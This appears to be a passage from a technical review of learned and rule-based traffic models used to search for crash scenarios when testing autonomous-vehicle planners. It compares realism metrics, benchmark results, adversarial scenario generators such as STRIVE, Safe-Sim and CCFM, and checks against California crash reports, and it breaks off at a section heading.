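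The IDM entry appears to be the one described in *SHRED* (Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which reports a score of 0.624 on a sample of the data, where replaying the recording itself scores only 0.692. Giving the IDM agents the recorded paths to follow and making them obey traffic lights raised the score to 0.663. These changes closed more than half of the gap without changing the car-following formula, so the 0.62 mostly reflects how well the program guessed where cars would be and where they were going.

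Hagedorn and colleagues also compare each model's average distance from the recorded trajectories over eight seconds, which is 0.75 m for SMART and 9.60 m for the IDM. An ordinary driver could produce the larger distance, since a simulated car that drives just 2.4 m/s faster than the recorded one is on average 9.6 m away from it over eight seconds.

SMART's realism score of 0.76 does not quite apply to the agents in the nuPlan experiment either. Hagedorn and colleagues retrained the model on nuPlan data and made it always choose the most probable movement, so that runs would be repeatable. If the model gives a driver a 60% chance of yielding and a 40% chance of pushing on, the simulated driver yields every time. Variety raises the realism score. In a test by Montali and colleagues, a model that produced 32 different futures scored 11% higher than the same model repeating its most likely future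 32 times.

The score can also reward a traffic model for reproducing apparent errors in the recordings. In Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, a copy of the human drivers with every recorded collision and road departure removed scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The recordings are of normal driving, but 4.2% of the sampled trajectories contain a collision and 16.3% a road departure, and Cornelisse argues that the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. The score also ignores how many collisions occur in a run, so ten count the same as one.

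SMART probably imitates everyday traffic better than the IDM, since it reacts to neighbouring lanes and can turn, change lanes and pull over. The realism score is much weaker evidence of how its drivers behave just before a crash. Montali and colleagues note that the Waymo data contain few examples of rare driving, such as distracted drivers.

### A second learned model, with the opposite result

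*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the IDM with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random trajectories and refines them step by step. The model controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, chosen by distance, relative speed and heading. The rest follow their recorded trajectories.

They first compared the traffic with the recording by computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and recorded time-to-collision (TTC) values. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. They measured diversity by the entropy of the trajectories, which rises as vehicles follow more varied paths.

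| Measure | Recording | IDM | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC divergence from the recording (× 10⁻²) | 0 | 6.15 | 1.49 |
| Diversity of trajectories | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Vehicles leaving the road | 4.36% | 0% | 4.79% |
| Collisions involving the ego vehicle | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

nuPlan-R may resemble the recording partly because some of its vehicles replay it, so the figures for the IDM are more informative. IDM agents keep longer TTCs than real drivers do, yet the ego vehicle has more collisions among them. In one junction example, an IDM agent sticks to the centre of its lane and cuts into the ego vehicle's path, while the learned agent moves slightly aside.

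Peng and colleagues then tested eight planners, several of which Hagedorn and colleagues had tested on the same hard benchmark. The table also includes log-replay scores from Distelzweig and colleagues.

| Planner | IDM | SMART | nuPlan-R | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75 | 74 | 67 | 65 |
| PDM-Hybrid (hybrid) | 76 | 72 | 67 | 66 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60 | 58 | 73 | 70 |
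| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 69 | 63 | 76 | 76 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 | 41 | 46 | 43 |
| Replayed human | 69 | 64 | 86 | – |

The two groups' IDM scores for these planners agree to within about a point, so the set-ups are comparable. But the groups reach conflicting conclusions about imitation planners: the IDM scores seem too high for these planners when compared with results from SMART, and too low for most of them when compared with results from nuPlan-R. Both replacements for the IDM are learned models that score well on realism.

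The last two columns suggest a reason, because every planner's nuPlan-R score is within four points of its log-replay score. The scores may be close because the diffusion model's drivers behave much like the recorded human drivers, which is the aim. Or too few vehicles may react to make much difference, in which case nuPlan-R has some of the weaknesses of log replay. Repeating the test with increasing numbers of reactive vehicles would help to tell these explanations apart.

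nuPlan-R also changed the ranking on the hard benchmark. PDM-Hybrid and PDM-Closed led among IDM agents, but Diffusion Planner and PlanTF overtook them. However, the benchmark's designers had selected the scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored worst, which puts it and its close relative PDM-Hybrid at a disadvantage. On randomly chosen scenarios, all eight planners kept their order.

### Does the benchmark punish leaving the human's path?

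*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, July 2026) offers another explanation for these shifts. Some benchmarks deduct points when the ego vehicle leaves the path the human driver took in the recording. The more the traffic reacts, the less that path suits the situation, so a planner that sensibly takes another path loses points. The paper argues that this partly explains the results of both nuPlan studies.

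Their own experiment shows how large such a penalty can be. They ran their controller in 150 Waymo scenarios and checked it against 25 driving rules. On the two rules that depend on the recorded path, which allow deviations of 2.4 m and 4 m, it complied 10.1 percentage points less often than the replayed human. On 16 safety and traffic rules, the average difference was 0.04 points. Across all 25 rules, the controller did worse than the human in 44 scenarios and better in 32. On the 16 rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

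However, they used IDM agents throughout, so they did not measure whether the penalty grows when traffic reacts more.

The replayed human provides a partial test of whether a change of traffic alone can lower a score. Its score fell from 80 to 76 in Hagedorn and colleagues' ordinary scenarios and from 69 to 64 in the hard ones. Path rules cannot explain these drops, because a replay never leaves the path and so always scores 100% on those rules, as Hajieghrary and colleagues prove. The 13 planners lost an average of 3.9 points in the ordinary scenarios and 3.7 in the hard ones, and a change of traffic alone can evidently cause a drop of that size.

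The test isn't conclusive, because the replayed human can't react to traffic. If a SMART agent brakes where the recorded car did not, a planner can slow down but the replayed human drives on, so the planners' losses could have a different cause. But the parts of the nuPlan score that Hagedorn and colleagues list do not include distance from the recorded path. Only progress might depend on the recording, if the benchmark compares it with how far the human drove. Rules about following the recorded path also can't explain why the replayed human gained 17 points in nuPlan-R. The objection is a good reason to report path-following separately from safety, but a weak explanation for these shifts.

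### Hidden failures and invented ones

Unlike these benchmarks, a search often steers the agents towards the ego vehicle, so a simple traffic model causes a different kind of error.

Passive agents can hide a planner's failures. Montali and colleagues call IDM agents overly accommodating. A planner that pulls out too close in front of faster traffic can avoid a collision because the IDM car behind brakes at once. A search that varies only the starting positions will miss this fault whenever the IDM car brakes in time.

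When a search steers simple agents to attack the planner, it can produce spurious failures. Examples include the pedestrians who walked into stopped cars in adaptive stress testing and the 69 rear-end collisions in the AV-Fuzzer rerun. The search rewarded these agents for causing a crash, and nothing in their model made them avoid one.

A test can contain both errors, and they do not cancel out. If the search controls one car and IDM controls the rest of the traffic, the first car may cause crashes that no planner could prevent, while the IDM cars may hide the planner's mistakes by braking in time.

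The benchmark results are averages over fixed scenes, but a search looks for the worst cases, so the results don't show how large either error is in a search. A traffic model that shifts the average by 4 points might change most of the crashes found or almost none. None of these studies runs the same search under two traffic models.

Such an experiment would use the same planner, search parameters, danger score and number of runs, once with IDM agents and once with SMART agents. The developer would then restart every crash scenario under the other model. A crash that happens only among IDM agents may be an artefact of their abrupt braking or their failure to make room. If it happens only among SMART agents, the cause may be a planner fault that doesn't show up with IDM agents, or a mistake by SMART, so someone has to check what the other driver did.

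One restart per crash is not enough if SMART always picks the most likely movement. With random sampling turned on, a driver with a 40% chance of continuing would do so in about 8 of 20 restarts, and the developer would see how often the crash depends on that choice.

Restarting crash scenarios takes far less computation than searching for them, so a developer can search with the IDM and use the slower learned model only on the crashes found. This helps remove crashes that happen only with the IDM, but it can't recover those that happen only with the learned model, because the first search never recorded them.

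## Searching with traffic models learned from data

A search has to use a learned traffic model from the start to find the crashes that only that model can produce. It can vary the model's inputs (such as a driver's destination), change the numbers that represent a driver's behaviour inside the network, or push the output towards danger while the network is generating it.

### How a network learns to drive

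Developers train most of these models on short pieces of recorded drives. The network receives the map and the first one to three seconds of each piece, and learns to predict what every vehicle does over the next few seconds. It usually outputs accelerations and turning rates, which a simple model of vehicle motion turns into a path, so a car cannot jump sideways.

Many situations could have continued in more than one way. If the network had to give a single best guess, it might average a driver who changes lanes with one who stays, and drive along the lane marking. A diffusion model avoids this by learning to remove noise. During training, the program mixes a recorded sequence of movements *x* with random noise ε:

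*z* = √ᾱ *x* + √(1 − ᾱ) ε.

ᾱ ranges from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (almost all noise). The network receives *z*, the map and the earlier traffic, and learns to recover *x*. To generate new traffic, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over 100 steps, and different starting noise leads to different driving behavior.

In closed-loop simulation, the agents carry out only the first part of the generated movement. The network then generates a new continuation from the new situation, so the agents can react to the ego vehicle. This repetition is slow, and Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn in *MDG* that errors can also build up over the cleaning steps until the result no longer resembles the training data. Their model can generate the movements in a single step.

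### Choosing where the other driver wants to go

The easiest way to search is to vary the network's inputs without changing the network. AdvScene varies another vehicle's starting position, speed and destination. Mondelli and colleagues vary only the destination, using ProSim, a traffic model that accepts a goal position for each agent.

At the start of a run, ProSim combines the map, the starting states and the goals into an encoding for each agent. At each step, it uses this encoding and all agents' current positions to choose the agent's movements. The planner under test receives the same positions, and its plan replaces the one ProSim made for the ego vehicle.

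The search chooses only two numbers to set a goal, compared with 400 to drive a car through the bicycle model for 20 seconds. Bayesian optimisation chose the goals from the whole drivable area ahead of the other car, and the danger score was the smallest distance between the two cars. The table compares 75 of these guided runs with 75 runs that used well-spread random goals.

| Other car starts | Collisions, random → guided | Average smallest distance | Average TTC |
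|---|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% → 16% | 2.72 → 1.91 m | 0.84 → 0.53 s |
| In front, to the right | 12% → 35% | 3.01 → 1.84 m | 1.34 → 0.66 s |
| Behind | 3% → 21% | 4.22 → 1.98 m | 1.39 → 0.63 s |

In total, the guided search produced about 54 crashes and random goals about 11. When the other car started in front, the crashes came from braking that the planner did not predict. When it started behind, the crashes happened because it overtook and moved into the right-hand lane at the same time as the ego vehicle, whose planner ignores cars behind it. Random goals hardly tested this weakness, because the ego vehicle drove nearly the same path in most of those runs. A measure of how much its path varied between runs was 0.39 with random goals and 4.48 with guided ones.

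The experiment tested only one planner with one other car on a motorway. It measured danger and diversity but not realism. Mondelli and colleagues call the behaviour realistic because ProSim learned from real traffic, but they used the network without further training, on a map converted from another format. A guided search also favours unusual goals. A car travelling at 30 m/s must brake very hard to end up at a goal 50 m ahead, and few recorded drivers braked that hard. Comparing the braking in the crash runs with recorded braking would have been a simple check.

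### Searching inside the network

Drivers with the same goal can still differ in whether they hesitate on the way or squeeze through a small gap. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, a tool that can also search over such differences. Its traffic model compresses each vehicle's future movement into a short list of numbers, called the *latent code*, and can turn any code back into movement. The model also learns a *prior*, which gives the probability of each code for the current map and traffic. Codes drawn from the prior produce ordinary driving.

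STRIVE starts from eight seconds of recorded traffic and finds codes that reproduce it. It keeps the first two seconds and then changes the codes to reduce the sum of four penalties:

- the distance between the ego vehicle and the other cars
- how improbable the codes are under the prior
- how far the codes have moved from the recorded scene
- collisions among the other cars, and departures from the road

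The distance penalty applies mostly to the car closest to crashing. A car at distance *d* from the ego vehicle has a weight proportional to e^(−*d*), so if one car passes at 2 m and another at 5 m, their weights are 95% and 5%. The penalty for improbable codes reverses these weights, giving 5% to the car at 2 m and 95% to the car at 5 m.

Rempe and colleagues chose these weights because their recordings contain no collisions, and the cars would rarely crash into the planner with a strong prior. STRIVE therefore keeps the surrounding traffic lifelike but largely exempts the *attacker*, the car that causes the crash, from this requirement. The main remaining limit on the attacker is the bicycle model, which keeps all cars' movements physically plausible.

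STRIVE also gives the ego vehicle a code and keeps adjusting that code to match what the planner does. This provides an approximate gradient through the planner's reactions, which KING leaves out. For a rule-based planner, the approximation was off by 1.23 m on average.

After finding a crash, STRIVE checks whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it. It adjusts the ego vehicle's code to find a probable path without a collision, and adjusts the other cars' codes only to keep their movements the same. If it finds no such path, it discards the scenario. The rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals, and STRIVE found a collision-free path for 86.8% of these crashes.

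Searching for an escape manoeuvre is a lenient test of whether a crash was avoidable, because the optimisation knows the attacker's whole future trajectory. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that such a solution can respond before the attack begins. In the 16 m cut-in, an ego vehicle that began slowing at 1 m/s² four seconds before the other car pulled out would be 8 m further back and 4 m/s slower by the time it did. The crash would count as avoidable, even though no driver would have had a reason to slow down that early.

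To test whether the learned model helps, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that adjusts one car's acceleration through a bicycle model. The ego vehicle replayed its recorded drive. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's attackers accelerated and braked about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and hit the edge of the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%). More of STRIVE's crashes were avoidable (83.5% against 73.4%). Its attackers were also more probable under its own traffic model, but this is weak evidence because STRIVE optimises that probability.

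The crashes also helped improve the planner somewhat. Retuning its settings on ordinary and altered scenes cut the collision rate from 68.6% to 51.4% in unseen altered scenes, but raised it from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones because the planner had become too aggressive for everyday traffic. With a second group of settings that a small network switches on in dangerous situations, the rate was 54.3% in altered scenes and 4.6% in ordinary ones. Many of the remaining head-on and rear crashes happened because the planner could not change lanes, which no setting could fix.

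### Steering the output

A diffusion model removes noise from its output gradually, so a search can adjust that output along the way. *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* does this to make cars reach a goal or keep to a speed limit. *Safe-Sim*, by Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, does it to make one car attack the ego vehicle.

At each cleaning step *k*, the network makes an estimate *x̂* of the finished movements. Safe-Sim shifts this estimate before the next step:

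*x̃* = *x̂* − α Σₖ ∇*J*(*x̂*).

Here *J* is the objective that the method tries to reduce, ∇*J* is its gradient with respect to the noisy movements at that step, α is the strength of the guidance and Σₖ is the amount of noise the model allows at step *k*. The objective has two parts:

*J* = ρ *J*_attack + *J*_regular.

*J*_attack rewards a small distance to the ego vehicle and controls the relative speed and the TTC. *J*_regular penalises leaving the route and hitting other simulated agents. ρ is zero for ordinary traffic.

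Suppose the attacker is ahead of the ego vehicle, the network's current estimate is that it brakes gently at 0.5 m/s², and *J* is the distance between the cars after two seconds. Each extra 1 m/s² of braking shortens that distance by 2 m, so the gradient is 2. If α and Σₖ multiply to 0.1, the shift adds 0.2 m/s² and the attacker brakes at 0.7 m/s². In the next step, the network may move the value back towards ordinary driving. α determines the balance between ordinary and dangerous driving in the final behaviour.

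The published distance term starts with a minus sign. With the update above, this sign would drive the attacker away from the ego vehicle, so anyone implementing the formula needs to remove it.

On nuScenes, a public dataset with 5.5 hours of driving, Safe-Sim caused collisions in 43.2% of scenarios and STRIVE in 36.4%. These percentages fit a sample of 44 scenarios, which would mean 19 crashes against 16. Safe-Sim had a much clearer lead in realism, with a *realism distance* of 0.38 against 0.85 for STRIVE, where lower is better. To calculate this distance, Chang and colleagues compare histograms of acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) with those of recorded traffic. The distance measures how much of one histogram would have to move, and how far, to match the other.

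### The price of a stronger attack

Chang and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack within Safe-Sim by changing the weight of the TTC term.

| Weight of the TTC term | Collisions | Realism distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.2% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 53.6% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 60.7% | 0.81 |

A stronger attack produced more crashes and slightly less realistic movement. The effect is small, and the percentages are consistent with 27, 30 and 34 crashes in 56 scenarios, so the exact increase in crashes with attack strength is uncertain.

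A second experiment removed *J*_regular. Collisions rose from 23.9% to 53.5%, and the share of attackers that left the road rose from 13.8% to 23.1%, but the realism distance stayed at 0.58. A car can cross a pavement with ordinary acceleration, so this measure cannot detect that behaviour. It also averages over every simulated agent, and one reckless driver among ten normal ones changes the histograms very little. A low realism distance therefore shows that traffic as a whole moves smoothly, but a developer still has to check whether a person would drive as the attacker did.

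The number of cars taking part in the attack also affects collisions and realism. *RiskFlow* compared several methods, letting each steer between two and ten vehicles, and scored both measures from 0 for the worst result in the comparison to 1 for the best. With more vehicles, STRIVE's collision score rose from 0.68 to 1.00 and its realism score fell from 0.62 to 0.14. RiskFlow's own realism score fell less, from 0.92 to 0.58, but its collision score never exceeded 0.55 in this test.

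### Stronger attacks in 2026

*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) requires a predicted collision, whereas steering of the kind Safe-Sim uses only encourages one. It first picks an attacker and a type of collision, such as a cut-in or a side impact. It then generates the attacker's movements with *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion, and adjusts them after every step until the predicted impact has the required contact point, angle and speed. The prediction assumes a path for the ego vehicle, so the planner can still avoid the crash by driving differently. The ego vehicle collided with the chosen car in 8.2% of scenes without any attack, 10.2% with ordinary steering and 46.4% with CCFM's requirement.

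CCFM's large lead over Safe-Sim, which reached 25.8% in the same test, disappears if we leave out crashes in which the attacker rear-ended the ego vehicle.

| Method | Collisions | Share hitting the ego vehicle's rear | Collisions without these | Realism distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.83 |
| Safe-Sim | 25.8% | 10.2% | 23.2% | 0.63 |
| CCFM | 46.4% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 0.78 |

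The driver behind is to blame for most rear impacts. Li, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

*CrashDiffuser* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help generate a requested type of crash, at the front, side or rear of the ego vehicle. The model, which can process images as well as text, receives overhead pictures of the scene. It labels each second of driving with how the attacker should change speed, whether it should turn, and how far the attack has progressed. A diffusion model turns these labels into movement. In a single attempt, the attacker hit an ego vehicle driven by the IDM in 50.3% of scenes. Within three attempts, it hit the vehicle in 68.0% of scenes, but on the requested side in only 40.1%.

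The language model may contribute less to these results than it appears to. In a separate test with an ego vehicle that did not react, collisions occurred within three attempts in 88.9% of scenes when the diffusion model received correct labels and in 62.2% when it received none. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels in two different ways, the rates were still 88.2% and 86.7%. Having labels made collisions more common, but it hardly mattered whether the labels suited the scene.

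CrashDiffuser learned its adversarial behavior from 441 crashes generated by another search tool, not from real ones. Its paths resemble recorded paths, but its accelerations do not resemble recorded accelerations, and its realism distance of 1.21 is the worst of the six methods compared. The next table lists collision rate and realism distance for the same methods in three studies.

| Method | In the Safe-Sim study | In the CCFM study | In the CrashDiffuser study |
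|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 36.4%, 0.85 | 20.8%, 0.83 | 44.7%, 1.06 |
| Safe-Sim | 43.2%, 0.38 | 25.8%, 0.63 | 14.1%, 0.31 |
| CCFM | – | 46.4%, 0.78 | – |
| CrashDiffuser | – | – | 50.3%, 1.21 |

Safe-Sim causes more crashes than STRIVE in two studies and fewer than a third as many in the other. The CrashDiffuser study used different recordings and a different planner from the other two. Those two both used nuScenes and the same rule-based planner, but their figures also differ, so it is safest to compare only figures from the same column. In both 2026 studies, the new method caused the most crashes and had a worse realism distance than Safe-Sim. But in a further CCFM test on nuPlan, both methods had a realism distance of 0.33, while CCFM caused collisions in 83.1% of scenes and Safe-Sim in 42.1%.

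Zeng and colleagues use a language model to translate a description of a scenario into a formal specification, a task that seems to suit it better. A program checks the result and returns any errors for repair. The specification might require the gap to fall below 10 m at some point. If the smallest gap is 12 m, the scenario misses the requirement by 2 m, and the solver can use this number to improve the attack. To be accepted, the scenario must later meet the same specification, even if its danger score is high.

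Each condition also specifies which vehicle it may change. Without this rule, a condition that keeps the ego vehicle safe can push the attacker away and prevent the attack. The solver first plans the attack against an ego vehicle that does not react. It then plans the ego vehicle's response, which can take the attacker's movements into account only from the moment the attack begins. This removes the foresight that makes STRIVE's check too lenient.

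A separate check counted a scenario as valid only if the crash was avoidable. The share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than with a conventional objective tuned separately for each scenario type. Written descriptions produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash types that the public data can represent. One valid scenario per type is a weak requirement, but this is the most promising of the 2026 methods for a developer who needs both fair tests and many crashes.

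### Why learned drivers are weakest just before a crash

STRIVE, Safe-Sim, CCFM and RiskFlow all learned from nuScenes, whose few hours of recordings contain no collisions. Larger datasets help, but near-crashes are still a tiny fraction of normal traffic. Training rewards a low average error, so it does little to correct errors on such rare events. If one training example in a thousand is an emergency, and the network's error there is ten times as large as elsewhere, the average error rises by only 0.9%. Song and colleagues, who surveyed 91 studies, list poor performance on rare kinds of data among the common limitations of generative models.

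A search makes this worse because it looks for the situations on which the network has the least training data. The attacker's behaviour in those situations may correctly reflect how a human would react, or it may be the network's error. STRIVE's training also penalises collisions, so its model learns to avoid them even when a real driver would have crashed.

Learned traffic models also produce collisions by mistake. When RiskFlow's network controlled five vehicles without any attack, at least two vehicles collided in 49% of scenes. The complete method, which includes the attack, produced a collision in 46%. The attack therefore did not raise the collision rate, and a developer who treated the 46% as the rate of successful attacks would mostly be counting the traffic model's errors. Running every scene once without the attack gives a baseline for these errors.

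Some developers try to fill the gap in the data. The dataset in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) adds about 10,000 simulated dangerous scenes to a similar number of real ones. It includes about 500 dangerous scenes from real roads, which at 20 seconds each amount to less than three hours of driving. None of the scenes contains a collision, so the model learns from near misses, and no data supports its behaviour in the last moments before an impact. The model can also learn quirks of the program that generated the simulated scenes.

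Another approach starts with the impact and generates the preceding seconds backwards. This guarantees a collision, but the network has to start from a position that was not in its training data. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) reports that randomly chosen impacts can lead to unrealistic paths, with many vehicles leaving the road. Its method therefore selects the moment of impact more carefully.

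Collecting more recordings would not be enough to make a learned model simulate drunk, distracted or panicking drivers. Such drivers are rare, and the recordings show where a car went but not whether its driver was looking at a phone. A network trained only on positions and a map will model late braking as an unlikely variation of normal driving, and it has no input for distraction that a developer could set.

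### Adding hand-written behaviour

Mondelli and colleagues recommend combining learned and hand-written driver models, but they did not build or test such a combination. Several tools already combine the two differently, using hand-written rules to plan the attack.

Safe-Sim can start from a hand-written path for the attacker. A rule finds where the lanes of the attacker and the ego vehicle cross, then picks an acceleration and a sideways offset that should produce the desired collision. The program adds noise to this path, and the diffusion model removes the noise in a way that brings the path closer to human driving. With ᾱ = 0.81 in the noise formula, the hand-written path is multiplied by 0.9 before the noise is added. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model change the path more, which reduces the developer's control over the result.

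This made the point of impact vary much more (the variation score rose from 1.62 to 5.44), and the collision rate rose from 23.9% to 29.0%. The realism distance was almost unchanged, although it is a poor measure of the attacker's behaviour.

In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a vehicle controlled by the diffusion model starts to cut in when a distance condition is met, or to brake when the ego vehicle reaches a certain speed. As with scripted agents, a cautious planner may never trigger either maneuver.

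None of these rules describes an impaired driver, but a developer could add such a rule by interrupting the learned model. In the earlier example, a driver reads a message for two seconds while following the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, 47 m behind. A hand-written rule would hold the car's speed constant for those two seconds before the network resumes control. If the ego vehicle brakes at 7 m/s² throughout that time, the gap shrinks to 33 m and the closing speed reaches 14 m/s.

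The network now has to brake in a situation that its training data hardly contain. It might brake fully, as a frightened driver would, or continue with the gentle braking that appears thousands of times in those data. It would be more dependable to keep using the hand-written rule until the emergency is over, with a reaction time and a braking limit taken from studies of real drivers. The learned model would drive the surrounding traffic, where the test needs ordinary behaviour.

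This arrangement requires the developer to make more assumptions, such as how long the driver looks away and how hard the driver then brakes. But an engineer can read and change these assumptions, which is difficult with a neural network. The arrangement would also allow tests with a distracted driver in otherwise realistic traffic, which neither kind of model does well alone.

### Minutes for a few seconds of driving

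Learned models are much slower than the IDM. STRIVE takes six to seven minutes for a scenario with ten agents, even with its approximation of the planner. In the bicycle-model comparison, estimating the gradients by repeated trials was about 40 times slower and took hours per scenario. CrashDiffuser takes about 15 seconds to simulate one second of driving on an expensive data-centre processor, so a 20-second scenario takes five minutes.

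Much of the computing time in diffusion models goes to removing noise repeatedly. RiskFlow generates movements in one step, while the three diffusion methods it was compared with use 100. On one graphics card, RiskFlow took 48.6 seconds per scene, and the diffusion methods took between 1.7 and 18 minutes. Zeng and colleagues save time by processing many starting scenes together, and they solved about nine times as many cases per hour this way.

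A slow method can still take less computing time overall if it needs few runs for each useful crash. On nuScenes, CCFM took 123 seconds to simulate eight seconds of traffic, and Safe-Sim took 129. Dividing these times by the collision rates gives about four and a half minutes of computing per crash for CCFM and just over eight for Safe-Sim. If rear impacts don't count, both need about nine minutes per crash.

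The 11,000 runs that Zhou allowed each search method would take one computer about 16 days at CCFM's speed. Learned models are therefore much better suited to searches that need tens or hundreds of runs, such as the one with ProSim, than to searches that need many thousands.

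## Checking found scenarios against real crashes, other simulators and test tracks

Zhou's search left well over a thousand crash scenarios, far too many to reproduce on a test track. A developer can run the cheap checks first and use the expensive ones only on the crashes that remain. The table lists seven checks, roughly in order of cost, for crashes that a reference driver could have avoided.

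| Check | Cost per crash | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Under a second | Impossible braking, swerves and jumps | Possible movements that nobody would make |
| Likelihood under recorded driving | Seconds | Very unusual movements | Whether an unusual driver is drunk or unreal |
| Crash records | Minutes | Missing or overrepresented kinds of crash | How the drivers behaved |
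| Ratings by people or language models | Minutes | Behaviour without any evident reason | Simulator errors that look normal |
| Reruns in the same simulator | Ten minutes to two hours of computing | Crashes that depend on chance | Errors the simulator makes every time |
| A second simulator | Similar, after weeks of setting up | Errors in one simulator | Errors that both simulators share |
| A test track | Two to three hours of staff time per run | Errors in simulated sensors, tyres and timing | Whether a real driver would behave that way |

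### Physical limits and recorded driving

For the first check, a program reads every road user's positions and speeds from the log and looks for accelerations that tyres could not provide. Braking and cornering need a joint limit because they share the same grip. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s², a car that brakes at 6 m/s² while cornering at 6 m/s² would pass separate checks on braking and cornering, but its combined acceleration is √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 m/s², which is more than the tyres can provide.

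Few simulator errors are obvious violations of physics. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) watched videos of 40 tests whose results changed from run to run. Only one broke the laws of physics, with the streets disappearing and the ego vehicle no longer on the ground.

The next check compares the simulated driver who causes the crash with recorded drivers, for example by looking up how hard people brake after cutting in. It should exclude the surrounding traffic. Waymo's realism score can't replace this check because it measures how realistic a traffic model is across many scenes.

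Suppose a database contains 10,000 cut-ins, and in none of them did the driver brake as hard as in the found crash. By the 3/*p* rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cut-ins involve such braking. Multiplying the probabilities of separate measurements can also understate how likely a crash is. If 1 in 100 drivers cuts in this closely and 1 in 100 brakes this hard, the combination has a probability of 1 in 10,000 only if the two are independent. If a tenth of the close cut-ins involve hard braking, the probability is 1 in 1,000. A low likelihood therefore justifies a closer look at a crash but is weak grounds for deleting it.

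### DeepScenario and the California crash reports

Crash records cover the rare events that ordinary recordings lack. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi) compares real crashes of automated vehicles with simulated ones from DeepScenario, a public dataset. DeepScenario's developers used random, greedy and reinforcement-learning searches to make Apollo crash on four San Francisco roads.

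The real crashes came from reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Of 603 reports, Song and colleagues dropped 67 older ones that were hard to read and 254 in which a person was driving, which left 282. The second filter may have removed some relevant crashes, if safety drivers took over just before impact. They also dropped one unclear simulated case and kept 1,049.

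They compared five attributes that they could extract from both sources. Four describe the surroundings.

| Attribute | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Dry road surface | 94.0% | 50.8% |
| No unusual road condition | 96.8% | 100% |

The fifth attribute is the type of collision.

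| Collision type | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rear end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Broadside | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Head-on | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Vehicle hits an object | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Vehicle hits a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Other, such as a crash with a bicycle | 3.9% | 0% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but many of them follow from DeepScenario's settings. The developers gave sunshine and rain equal shares and never included bicycles, snow or roadworks. The almost equal split of crashes between sunshine and rain is more informative, because it suggests that simulated rain hardly affected Apollo's driving. Song and colleagues are similarly concerned that darkness may not have affected the simulated sensors as it would real ones.

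The California figures are also hard to interpret. Only 5% of the crashes happened in rain, although San Francisco had rain on 18.6% of days in 2023. This doesn't show that rain is harmless, since it rarely rains all day and the companies don't publish how much they test in the rain.

In a second comparison, Song and colleagues measured how close each simulated crash was to a real one. They turned every crash into a list of 32 zeros and ones, with one place for each possible value of each attribute. Two crashes that differ in one attribute differ in two places, so their lists are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. They then compressed each list to six numbers and measured the distances between all distinct combinations of attributes, 24 simulated and 40 real.

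Of the 24 simulated combinations, 17 had an exact match among the real ones. Judged by the distances between real combinations, every simulated crash resembled a real one. The largest distance from a simulated combination to its nearest real one was 1.07, compared with a maximum of 1.40 from a real combination to its nearest real neighbour.

However, this standard is very lenient. DeepScenario used two kinds of weather and two of lighting, and its crashes fell into six types. The road surface followed the weather and the road condition never changed, so only 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 combinations were possible, and all 24 appear in the dataset. The dataset would have matched the California reports just as well if the other cars had driven absurdly, as long as the same types of collision occurred.

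None of the five attributes describes what a driver did. For example, on a dry road in clear daylight, the slow planner might hit a car that cut in at 12 m, another planner might run into a queue that was visible for ten seconds, and an inattentive driver might hit an ego vehicle waiting at a red light. All three crashes are rear-end collisions with identical attributes, so the distance between them is zero.

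The California reports include some information about behaviour, such as whether a vehicle was stopping or changing lanes. But the DeepScenario files cover only three seconds, with one snapshot every half second, and give map coordinates to three decimal places, or steps of about 100 m. No snapshot from the 122 simulated crashes showed the vehicles touching. Song and colleagues could not replay the scenarios, because the simulator's maker had shut down its servers in 2022.

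A comparison like this can show that a set of crashes contains too many pedestrians or no bicycles, but it is not grounds for rejecting an individual crash, because a search is supposed to find crashes that have not happened yet.

### Asking people or language models

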